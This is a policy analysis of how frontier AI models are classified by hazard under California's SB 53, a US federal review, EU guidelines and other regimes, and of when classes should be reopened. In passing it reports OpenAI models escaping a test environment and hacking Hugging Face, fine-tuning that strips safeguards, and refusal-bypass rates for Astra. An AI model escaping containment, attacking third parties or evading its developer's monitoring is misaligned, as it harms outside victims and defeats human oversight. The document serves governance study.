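A month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released a coding model, and the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had skipped one of the requirements for that class, safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages the developer's work. The group didn't dispute the class itself.

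OpenAI denied breaking the law. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the company called its framework's wording ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone for long periods, and that it had explained this in the system card. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

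The Midas Project answered that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

A court could settle what OpenAI's framework required in February 2026 by reading it. It would have more trouble deciding whether the model had long-range autonomy, because there was no agreed test. It couldn't use the framework to decide whether the safeguards ought to depend on autonomy. If OpenAI had written that condition into the framework before the release, the complaint would have been much weaker, even though the model would have been just as dangerous.

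The Attorney General's office refused to confirm or deny an investigation, and no SB 53 penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have become public by early December. The dispute resumed in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that these models had worked alone for an extended period, so OpenAI could no longer rely on its February defence.

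Some experts went further and disputed the class itself. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*, several argued that the models appeared to be Critical, which would have obliged OpenAI to halt development. Johnston agreed, but he noticed a possible loophole, because the definition mentions unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer questions about the class at the time.

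Outsiders can therefore argue that a developer misapplied its own definition, and under SB 53 the Attorney General could take that argument to court. Vague definitions make such a case harder to win, which gives developers a reason to keep them vague. A developer may also dispute which definition counts. OpenAI, for example, has a separate framework for legal purposes, so it could argue that not every promise in its Preparedness Framework is enforceable under SB 53.

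The hack might not have triggered SB 53's incident-reporting rules either. Losing control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or is physically injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

California did act over the hack, but apparently not under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September as part of a wider inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in November, bringing claims under consumer protection law and for creating a public nuisance (CNA, *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*). News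 reports of the suit don't mention SB 53.

These older laws may suit the state better. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He can try to prove that whether or not OpenAI followed its framework. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones, which could cost far more than $1 million. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The court has yet to rule, and a lawsuit filed after an attack comes too late to correct the model's class before the attack.

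### New York, Illinois and the auditors

Ziosi reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's supervisor will be more specialised than California's, but outsiders will still mainly be able to challenge a developer's compliance with its framework rather than the thresholds the framework sets.

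Illinois SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could have examined the autonomy tests behind OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex, which the Midas Project couldn't do. Such audits would better check whether a company applied its criteria correctly. But an auditor who measures a company against its own framework has to accept a threshold of 15 exercises even if 10 would be wiser.

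The same distinction matters for California's 2026 laws on AI auditors. Independent auditors can dispute a model's class under the developer's definition if they can see the evidence. To dispute the definition itself, they also need a standard that the developer didn't write.

### The NSA decides which models are covered

The US federal government writes the criteria. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told several agencies to develop classified benchmarks for AI models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are covered.

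The review is voluntary and begins while a model is still in development. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, and the NSA's director decides. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and the developer and the government choose together which partners get early access. The order expressly does not create a mandatory licence for new models.

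Because the order's threshold depends on hacking ability, it could cover Model B as well as Model A. However, Model B may never be vetted. Semafor relays a Politico report that the vetting would focus on the leading US developers' top products and exempt cheaper AI software. The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but couldn't hack.

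The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

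CBS News (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. That month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

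The public therefore doesn't know what score makes a model covered, how many attempts the testers allow or whether they test with safeguards switched off. De Mooy (2026) adds in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that nobody has publicly defined when the 30 days begin, what would justify an extension or what happens when the time runs out. Developers have no published way to appeal, and there is no public rule for revisiting a decision after a model changes. About 100 organisations had early access to models by August, but the government hadn't published the criteria for choosing those organisations.

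The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The US Department of Energy also combines these roles for its nuclear facilities, but outsiders can read its thresholds and find mistakes in them, whereas they can do this with the NSA's benchmarks only if the government grants them access.

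### Nineteen days without Mythos and Fable

While agencies were writing the voluntary framework, the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted nineteen days. Anthropic had no published criteria for predicting the order and no defined process for getting the models back online. Businesses that had built products on the models lost an important supplier without warning.

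The Commerce Department formally made the decision. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the outcome to a contest for influence among people close to the president, including former AI adviser David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

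The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Commerce Department that tests advanced models, apparently tested the model days before it went offline. CAISI's director was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. But Transformer found that these evaluations seemed to have had little influence on the decision. CAISI had about $15 million in funding for the year, roughly a sixth of what its British counterpart, AISI, had, and no official or company was legally required to follow its advice.

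The case suggests that the US government can act much faster than the FDA did with surgical mesh. If Mythos and Fable posed an immediate danger, speed was valuable. But without published criteria or findings, outsiders can't tell whether the order prevented harm or needlessly shut down useful products. They also can't tell what changed when the models returned, so other developers have little guidance on how to avoid a similar order.

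The shutdown also makes the voluntary review look less voluntary. In the same period, OpenAI delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks, and only approved users had access. De Mooy thinks the companies probably calculated that resisting the government would be worse for them than cooperating. Model A's developer might reach the same conclusion, even though Executive Order 14409 gives it the right to refuse.

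### The case for secrecy and the critics' answer

Executive Order 14409 makes the benchmarks classified without explaining why, though it states that advanced AI raises new national security considerations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Publishing the tests could show criminals which methods work and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold.

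Semafor's columnist also argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the review really serves to give the government a head start on new capabilities. Officials would want to keep that advantage private, especially if they planned to use the models for cyberattacks or defence. This is a plausible reason for secrecy, but it also means the reviewers may have interests besides public safety. The NSA, for example, might consider a model both dangerous and valuable if it is unusually good at breaking into foreign networks.

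Critics mostly accept that some details should stay secret. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the government could protect the sensitive parts of its tests and still publish its definition of a covered model and its evaluation criteria. Otherwise, people may suspect that political connections decide which companies pass, and the dispute over Mythos and Fable makes that suspicion harder to dismiss.

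De Mooy points to the export rules for encryption and computer hardware. The government kept its assessment methods secret but published thresholds such as key lengths and processor speeds, so companies could work out whether the rules applied to them. Hacking ability is harder to measure than key length, but the government could publish a description such as "can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help" and keep the systems used in the test secret. Model A's developer couldn't calculate the model's class exactly from that description, but it would know which abilities to test for and could explain why it disagreed with a decision.

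De Mooy also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. There is much less reason to keep these figures secret than to protect the test questions, because the figures would not help anyone hack a bank and might show whether the government treats similar companies differently.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, classifies AI as "high-impact" based on its use in listed fields such as healthcare, hiring and lending. Companies must judge whether their systems are high-impact. They can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm, but a company that is confident in a wrong judgment has no reason to ask. The act also imposes safety duties on systems trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Model A would fall outside those duties, but a recruitment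 tool built on it could be high-impact.

China's main rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, don't classify models by dangerous capability. A provider must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities if it offers the public a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators can delay a launch, so they have more control before release than California does. But much of the assessment concerns what the service tells its users, including banned political content and discrimination. Model A could therefore pass despite being able to hack. The rules also don't apply to a model that a company uses internally and doesn't offer to the public in mainland China.

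The table compares these arrangements with the EU's upper class of general-purpose models.

| | Who writes the criteria? | Who applies them? | Who can overrule the result? | Who reopens it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Legislators decide who is covered; the developer writes its capability thresholds | The developer | A court, if the Attorney General shows that the developer broke its framework or misled the public | The developer, which reviews its framework yearly; the state reviews who is covered |
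| New York and Illinois | Much as in California | The developer, with yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | State enforcers, mainly on compliance with the developer's framework | Mainly the developer |
| US federal review | Federal agencies, in secret | The NSA's director, if the developer takes part | No published appeal | No published rule |
| South Korea | Legislators and the government | The company, which can ask the ministry to confirm | The ministry, which can investigate and order corrections | Mainly the company |
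| China | The government | The provider, whose assessment regulators review | Regulators | The provider, which must update its registration, and regulators |
| EU | Legislators and the Commission; the developer writes the tiers within the class | The developer, which notifies the Commission | The Commission, subject to the EU courts | The developer or the Commission |

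## When does a modified model need a new class?

A modified model needs a new class if the change moves it across the threshold for a different class. Only a full test can show that, and developers update their models too often to run one every time. Rule-makers therefore need a trigger, a sign that is easier to check and shows when someone should test again. The EU's main trigger is the amount of computing used for the modification, which detects heavy retraining but misses most changes that need little computing.

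### What can change after the tests

Five kinds of change can increase what a model does:

- Its developer trains it further.
- Another company fine-tunes it, which means training it on a smaller set of data, often for a particular purpose.
- Someone connects it to new tools, or to better software for planning and checking its work.
- Someone lets it do more computation for each answer.
- Someone removes its safeguards.

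A developer's update can affect a model's hazard even if the name stays the same. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview never completed AISI's simulated industrial network, but a later version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. More computation per answer can have as large an effect. In AISI's tests, a larger token budget, without any change to the weights, raised the most capable models' time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

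The evidence on fine-tuning and tools is older. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research from 2023 that estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gains as these techniques. Most matched more than a fivefold increase in compute, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training. On those figures, fine-tuning Model A with fewer than 4.5 × 10^23 extra operations could make it perform as if its training had taken 2.25 × 10^26. Outsiders may gain less from these techniques today if developers already use them before release.

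A model's safeguards are easy to remove, and people sometimes remove them by accident. Williams and colleagues describe one experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own programming interface so that it acted on harmful instructions. In another, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened the safeguards of several models.

If testers classified a model with its safeguards off, the class is still right after someone removes those safeguards. But the model no longer has the precautions its class requires, and the person who removed them may have no legal duty to replace them, so someone needs to become responsible for the modified model.

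In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg rank modifications by how heavily a customer intervenes, from lightest to heaviest: writing prompts, connecting the model to a company's documents, fine-tuning, and distillation. The ranking is useful for showing who has influenced a model's answers, but it is a poor guide to hazard. For example, fine-tuning Model A to write recipes is a heavier intervention than giving it a tool for running code, but the tool is more useful to a hacker.

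### Five possible triggers

| Reopen the class after | What this catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount of added training compute | Heavy retraining | Cheap fine-tuning, new tools, more computation per answer, lost safeguards |
| A measured change in behaviour | Broad changes, whatever caused them | A gain in one dangerous skill, if the comparison covers many skills |
| A jump on a short set of tests | Gains in the skills tested | Gains in other skills, and some gains that chance hides |
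| A set interval | Small changes that build up, and new tools | Anything that happens soon after a review |
| A change of use | New access, tools or sensitive settings | A more capable model that people use as before |

Added compute is the easiest to check, since whoever does the training has to plan and pay for it. A short set of tests measures the hazard more directly, but the results are noisy. Suppose Model A's developer runs the 20 hacking exercises on each new version and orders a full assessment if the score rises from 14 to 17 or more. A version that still succeeds 70 percent of the time would trigger a full assessment about one time in nine. A version whose true success rate had risen to 85 percent would fail to trigger one about one time in three. False alarms lead only to some unnecessary testing. Misses are more worrying, but the developer could reduce them by using more exercises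 or a lower threshold.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must have it assessed again after a change that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose, unless the provider planned the change and had it assessed at the start. The FDA similarly lets makers of medical software make changes under an agreed plan.

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) say this would be difficult to extend to general-purpose models because they have no intended purpose to alter. The researchers also know of no technique for predicting how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon. Model A's developer could agree in advance on which tests to run after an update, but couldn't promise the results.

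No single trigger covers all five kinds of change. A reasonable combination would be a short test for every new version and a full assessment both at fixed intervals and whenever the model gets substantially more computation, new tools or access to sensitive systems. Reassessment after new tools or access would be hard to enforce for Model B, because its developer doesn't know what people connect it to.

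### The EU's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, anything a developer does to its model after the main training run begins, or has others do on its behalf, counts as work on the same model, both before and after release. If Model A's developer doubled its training compute, the result would legally still be Model A. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier draft, confirms that the compute threshold for creating a new model applies only to outsiders.

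The Commission chose this broad view because developers combine, compress and retrain models so often that it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. The developer of a systemic-risk model must still check its updates, because the duty to assess risks continues and may include more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. But no particular update requires the developer to revisit the tiers it has defined under the Code of Practice, so whether it does depends largely on how seriously it takes that duty.

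For a model released before August 2025, the Commission applies the later compliance deadline of August 2027 throughout the model's lifecycle. Because every version counts as the same model, a developer could argue that the later deadline also covers a much more capable version trained in 2026.

Developers can also add a lot of training compute before a model reaches the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. Under the guidelines, Model B's total is 3.2 × 10^24 operations if the training examples that Model A generated aren't public. Model B's developer could add 6.8 × 10^24 more, over five times what it used for the original training, before reaching the threshold.

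A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. The Commission considers that company the provider of a modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, it uses a compute threshold:

computing used for the modification > 1/3 × computing used to train the original model

For Model A the threshold is 1.5 × 10^25 operations. A company would have to train all of Model A's parameters on another 5 trillion tokens to reach it, which would take the developer's 20,000 chips about 22 days. Suppose someone instead fine-tunes Model A on 10 million tokens of examples in which it obeys harmful requests. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes 3 × 10^19 operations, or 1/500,000 of the threshold. The fine-tuner would not become a provider under the one-third test, even though the modified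 model might assist anyone who asked for help with hacking.

The Commission calls the test "indicative", so it could still argue that removing safeguards had significantly changed the systemic risk. But a company reading the guidelines would have little warning of this, because they contain no other numerical test for modifications.

The Commission sensibly set the threshold as a fraction rather than a fixed number. Training a large model takes more computing than training a small one on the same text, so a fixed number would cover minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. The choice of one third is less well supported. The Commission expects a change of that size to be significant but cites no experiments showing where significant changes begin. It accepts that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

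If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing the original developer used, its threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that knows Model A's figure can therefore do more than four times as much training as one that doesn't before it becomes a provider. Estimates of the modifier's own computing can also be off by 30 percent, so a company that honestly reports 1.3 × 10^25 operations may have crossed the 1.5 × 10^25 threshold.

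A company that crosses the threshold for a systemic-risk model has to notify the Commission and take on the duties of the higher class, because the law presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The company's documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only its changes.

The 2025 guidelines may not be the latest version. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on the scope of the general-purpose rules to 18 July 2026. This is probably a mistake, because the known guidelines are dated 18 July 2025 and the article describes no changes to them. The AI Office has answered questions about models that another company modifies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology makes it necessary.

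### Measuring a change in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for a measure that tracks a model's behaviour more closely than compute does. They proposed two ways to judge whether a modified model behaves differently enough to count as a new one. Testers can compare the original and modified models directly, or predict the difference from facts about the modification.

One direct method compares capability profiles. Testers estimate the original model's level in four broad areas of thinking, do the same for the modified version, and add up the differences:

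distance = the sum, over all areas, of |original level − new level|

Suppose an update to Model A gives these results on an invented scale:

| Area | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Second | 3.5 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Third | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.3 |

The distance is 1.0, so the updated version would count as a new model if the threshold were 0.8. Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered using only the largest difference, here 0.4, but that would ignore the other changes. They prefer the sum because it accumulates over successive updates. Two updates that each raise the first area by 0.4 produce a distance of 0.8 from the original, the same as one update that raises it by 0.8. A developer therefore couldn't hide a large improvement by splitting it into smaller updates, as long as testers kept comparing new versions with the one they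 had originally classified.

The other direct method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Two good models will agree on many questions simply because both are usually right, so the method corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both versions answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would agree about 65 percent of the time, almost always because both were right. If the two versions agree 90 percent of the time, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71. A similarity of 1 means the versions always agree, and 0 means they agree only as often as unrelated models would. The full method uses the probability that each version assigns to every option, so it can also detect a change in confidence that doesn't change the chosen answer.

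The methods can disagree. If an update helps a model only with the hardest questions, its profile may change a lot while most of its answers stay the same. Another update might change which questions a model gets right but not its overall levels. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because general-purpose models have to handle many kinds of task, and a representative comparison of answers would need an impractically large set of benchmarks. They accept that comparing profiles won't identify a model as new when a modification improves it on only a few specific tasks.

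If fine-tuning raised Model A's score on the hacking exercises from 14 to 19 and changed nothing else, its profile might barely change, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to classify hazards. Comparing answers to hacking questions would be more likely to detect the change, and repeating the exercises would be better still. Pacchiardi and colleagues weren't trying to solve this problem, though, and they set aside the question of which changes move a model into or out of the systemic-risk class. They suggest that later work add a model's tendencies to its profile, which would matter for a model that had become less obedient but no more capable.

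Their second approach avoids testing every modified model. It relies on proxies such as the money, compute or data that went into the modification. Researchers first have to find out whether a proxy works:

1. Choose a kind of modification and the measures that describe it.
2. Design experiments that vary those measures.
3. Modify several models in these ways.
4. Measure how far each model's capability profile moves.
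5. If the measures predict the movement well enough, work out which value of the proxy corresponds to the threshold for the profile.

Suppose such experiments showed that a popular fine-tuning method usually moves a profile by 0.8 after 200 billion tokens. With a profile threshold of 0.8, the regulator could require companies using this method to report once they reach 200 billion tokens.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe these experiments but didn't run them. They warn that some fine-tuning methods achieve more than others with the same compute, so a result for one may not apply to another. Removing skills from a model is much easier than adding them, so a proxy has to account for which of the two a change does. They propose studying the few most popular methods, since nobody could study them all.

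They also decline to set a threshold for either approach, because they regard that as a policy choice and had no data on how many modified models a given threshold would cover. A regulator could start by running the comparison on past updates and checking which had moved a model across a dangerous-capability threshold. Even a well-chosen threshold would miss new tools, better prompts and surrounding software, because the researchers don't count these as changes to the model.

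### Model families

A registry could avoid some of these arguments by classifying related versions together. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments keep a registry of advanced models in which each developer groups similar versions into a family. The FDA similarly lets one entry cover several strengths of the same medicine. Without families, the number of entries could quickly become unmanageable. OpenAI's GPT-3 was originally a set of eight models, and by 2024 at least fifty could be called GPT-3.

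The developer would give full details only for the most capable version on each measure, but every version would have to meet the requirements that the most capable one triggers, so each in effect inherits its family's class. If Model A's hacking ability required stronger security, a small phone version in the same family would need that security too, even if it couldn't hack anything.

A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the family's previous best by, for example, 20 percent in size, training compute, training data or a dangerous capability. Otherwise the developer would only have to report its name. Model A would need a new entry after another 9 × 10^24 operations of training, whereas under the EU guidelines no amount of training by the developer creates a new model. Developers would also have to start a new family after two years, because better methods can make a model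 more capable without making it larger. They would have to confirm or correct each entry twice a year, even if the model hadn't changed. McKernon and colleagues considered quarterly updates too burdensome and yearly ones too slow.

The proposal anticipates that developers would put all their models into one family to save paperwork. Its main remedy is inheritance, which would apply the requirements for a single dangerous version to the whole family. All versions in a family would also need the same security and the same open-source status, so Model A could not share a family with a version that anyone can download. These rules give developers a reason to form sensible families only if the requirements are expensive to meet. The proposed register would impose no safety standards of its own, so until other laws did, developers would lose little by grouping all their models together.

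The 20 percent rule could be a bigger weakness. If each version only has to stay within 20 percent of the one before, a developer could increase training compute by 19 percent five times in a row and reach 2.4 times the original amount. It would not have to file a full entry unless two years had passed. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full entry would prevent this. A percentage rule for capability would also need reliable tests, which McKernon and colleagues acknowledged did not yet exist.

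### When a customer makes the change

Suppose a security company fine-tunes Model A to find flaws in its clients' networks, and the modified model completes 19 of the 20 exercises. Model A's developer may not know what the company changed, and the company may not know how the developer tested the original, so either could be poorly placed to reassess the hazard alone.

The Commission's rule leaves most of this work with the original developer. It shifts duties to modifiers whose changes exceed the one-third threshold, partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller changes. The Commission decides case by case who has modified a model, and control of the weights may be an important factor. If the security company fine-tunes Model A on the developer's servers, the developer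 might therefore count as the modifier. That would be sensible, because the developer could run a short test on each customer's version before switching it on.

Hacker and Holweg would give modifiers more responsibility. They would combine a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases a risk, so a dangerous fine-tune could count as a substantial modification even if it used little compute. A company that makes one would become both a provider under the AI Act and a manufacturer under EU product liability law. They also propose a database of models and modifications, and simpler compliance for small companies, which would still be liable for defects.

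The original developer and the modifier would also divide the testing. The developer would test the base model on standard benchmarks, and the modifier would test its version in the setting where people will use it. If the modified version misbehaved, investigators could run the same test on the base model to find out which company was at fault. This comparison works well when the modifier's data introduced a false answer. It is less fair when the modifier removed a refusal, because the base model would pass the test even though its developer had built the dangerous ability. Investigators would therefore also need to test the base model without safeguards.

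Williams and colleagues would have governments issue voluntary guidance to everyone, require original developers to plan for risky modifications, and regulate modifiers directly only if serious harms continue. They worry mainly about the number of companies involved. The Hugging Face website alone reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Regulating modifiers directly could burden small companies that pose little danger, and officials would struggle to supervise so many companies.

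Placing duties on the original developer might lead it to ban useful modifications or monitor customers closely to protect itself. If the law restricted only the original developer, the developer could set up a separate company to do fine-tuning that it wasn't allowed to do itself. The EU guidelines partly address this by counting work done on the provider's behalf as the provider's own. A third option, relying on lawsuits after harm occurs, avoids new regulation, but victims might find it hard to prove which company caused the harm.

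If governments do regulate modifiers, Williams and colleagues suggest covering anyone who changes an already regulated model and either knowingly weakens its safeguards or has another reason to think the risk has become unacceptable. Such reasons include a warning from the original developer and a large gain on dangerous tasks. These modifiers would have to register and show that the change was safe or that they had taken adequate precautions. The rule would cover the security company, because of its score of 19, and someone who used 10 million tokens to remove Model A's refusals.

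This test is much better suited to hazard than the one-third rule, but it would not cover people who modify Model B if only systemic-risk models were regulated. Also, criminals would ignore a duty to register, whichever model they used. For a downloadable model, the developer's last real chance to deal with cheap modifications is before release. The developer should therefore fine-tune the model, remove the safeguards and connect the usual tools, then base the class on the most dangerous version it can produce at a cost outsiders could afford.

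## When should a class change though the model has not?

Model A's class can become wrong even if nobody changes the model. Its developer may discover that it can do more than the first tests showed. Software companies may fix the kinds of flaw it exploits, or a rival may release a model that hacks just as well. Whoever wrote the class definitions may revise them.

New evidence about the model is the best reason to change its class. Changes in the world usually affect risk more than hazard, so they tend to justify different duties rather than a different class. A new definition can change a model's class even when no one has learned anything new about the model.

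### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

By early August 2026, a few days of internal tests on Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, had shown large gains in programming and hacking. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

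Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI still took precautions immediately. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and monitored the model wherever it acted as an agent. It also promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model.

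Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of research jobs were still waiting for more secure systems. Monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covered. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, but it linked that pause to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra.

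OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a web page that could run commands on the computer of anyone who opened it, and it gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

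OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models at that level. It attributed the new class to further evidence, though Astra is an imperfect example of an unchanged model because the company had continued some training in the meantime.

OpenAI could have argued from that evidence for keeping Astra at High, but it chose the class with the heavier duties. Under the definition, a model can qualify by finding unknown flaws only if it succeeds against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described only a few targets. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, found that the model did not succeed against fully hardened systems, though the two companies may have meant different things by "hardened".

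The choice did not stop OpenAI from selling Astra. In the same post, OpenAI judged the model's safeguards good enough for release, though they did not lower its class. In a test of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI also relied on filters and monitoring.

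On 3 September, Astra went to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days, according to launch terms quoted by Willison (2026). Only a small group of testers initially got its most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work. A Critical label may even help OpenAI commercially, because it shows buyers of defensive cybersecurity that the model is powerful. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales to these customers as a crucial source of revenue.

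Outsiders had to take most of this on trust.

| Date | What OpenAI announced | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out Critical and had paused some work | The published definition, but no test scores |
| 18 August | Some work and its largest planned training run remained on hold | Very little, since the work took place inside OpenAI |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical, with adequate safeguards for release | The two unknown flaws, once OpenAI gave the details to the software's maintainers; repeating the tests would require special access |
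| 3 September | Astra was becoming available | What the restricted version refused to do, but not what the full version could do |

A White House official confirmed in August that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This supports OpenAI's account of the delay, but not its account of what Astra could do. The September post gave no results from the outside tests OpenAI had promised.

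In November, OpenAI gave Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce more access. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They may find evidence that is relevant to a model's class, but OpenAI hasn't asked them to check its classifications. Researchers told Boise State Public Radio that the access was much narrower than OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

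Astra moved to a higher class 25 days after a public doubt, and OpenAI applied many of the precautions in the meantime. EU chemical suppliers can take up to six months to change a label after deciding on a more severe classification, which would be far too slow for a model that millions of people can use. But Astra was an easy case because no customer depended on it yet. If Model A's developer discovered a similar hazard after release, 50,000 businesses might lose a tool they use. A sensible rule would require the developer to protect the weights better at once, and to give customers short notice before removing functions that pose no immediate danger.

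### When can a class come down?

A downgrade is easiest to justify when the higher class was only a precaution. If a developer couldn't rule out a hazard in March and better tests rule it out in June, the reason for the higher class no longer applies. In its posts on Astra, OpenAI doesn't specify what evidence would return the model to High.

Better defences should normally change the duties attached to a model rather than its class, because hazard is assessed without counting protection. A vaccine, for example, might save many lives after an attack, but it wouldn't reduce a model's ability to help someone make the virus. The distinction is harder to draw for hacking thresholds because they describe a model by the systems it can defeat, which depends partly on how well those systems are defended.

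Software companies might spend a year using AI to repair their products. If testers then build 20 new exercises from current software and Model A completes 5 of them, the 95 percent interval for its success rate runs from about 9 to 49 percent. That puts Model A just below an upper class that begins at 50 percent. With six successes, the interval would reach 54 percent, so Model A could not be placed below the upper class.

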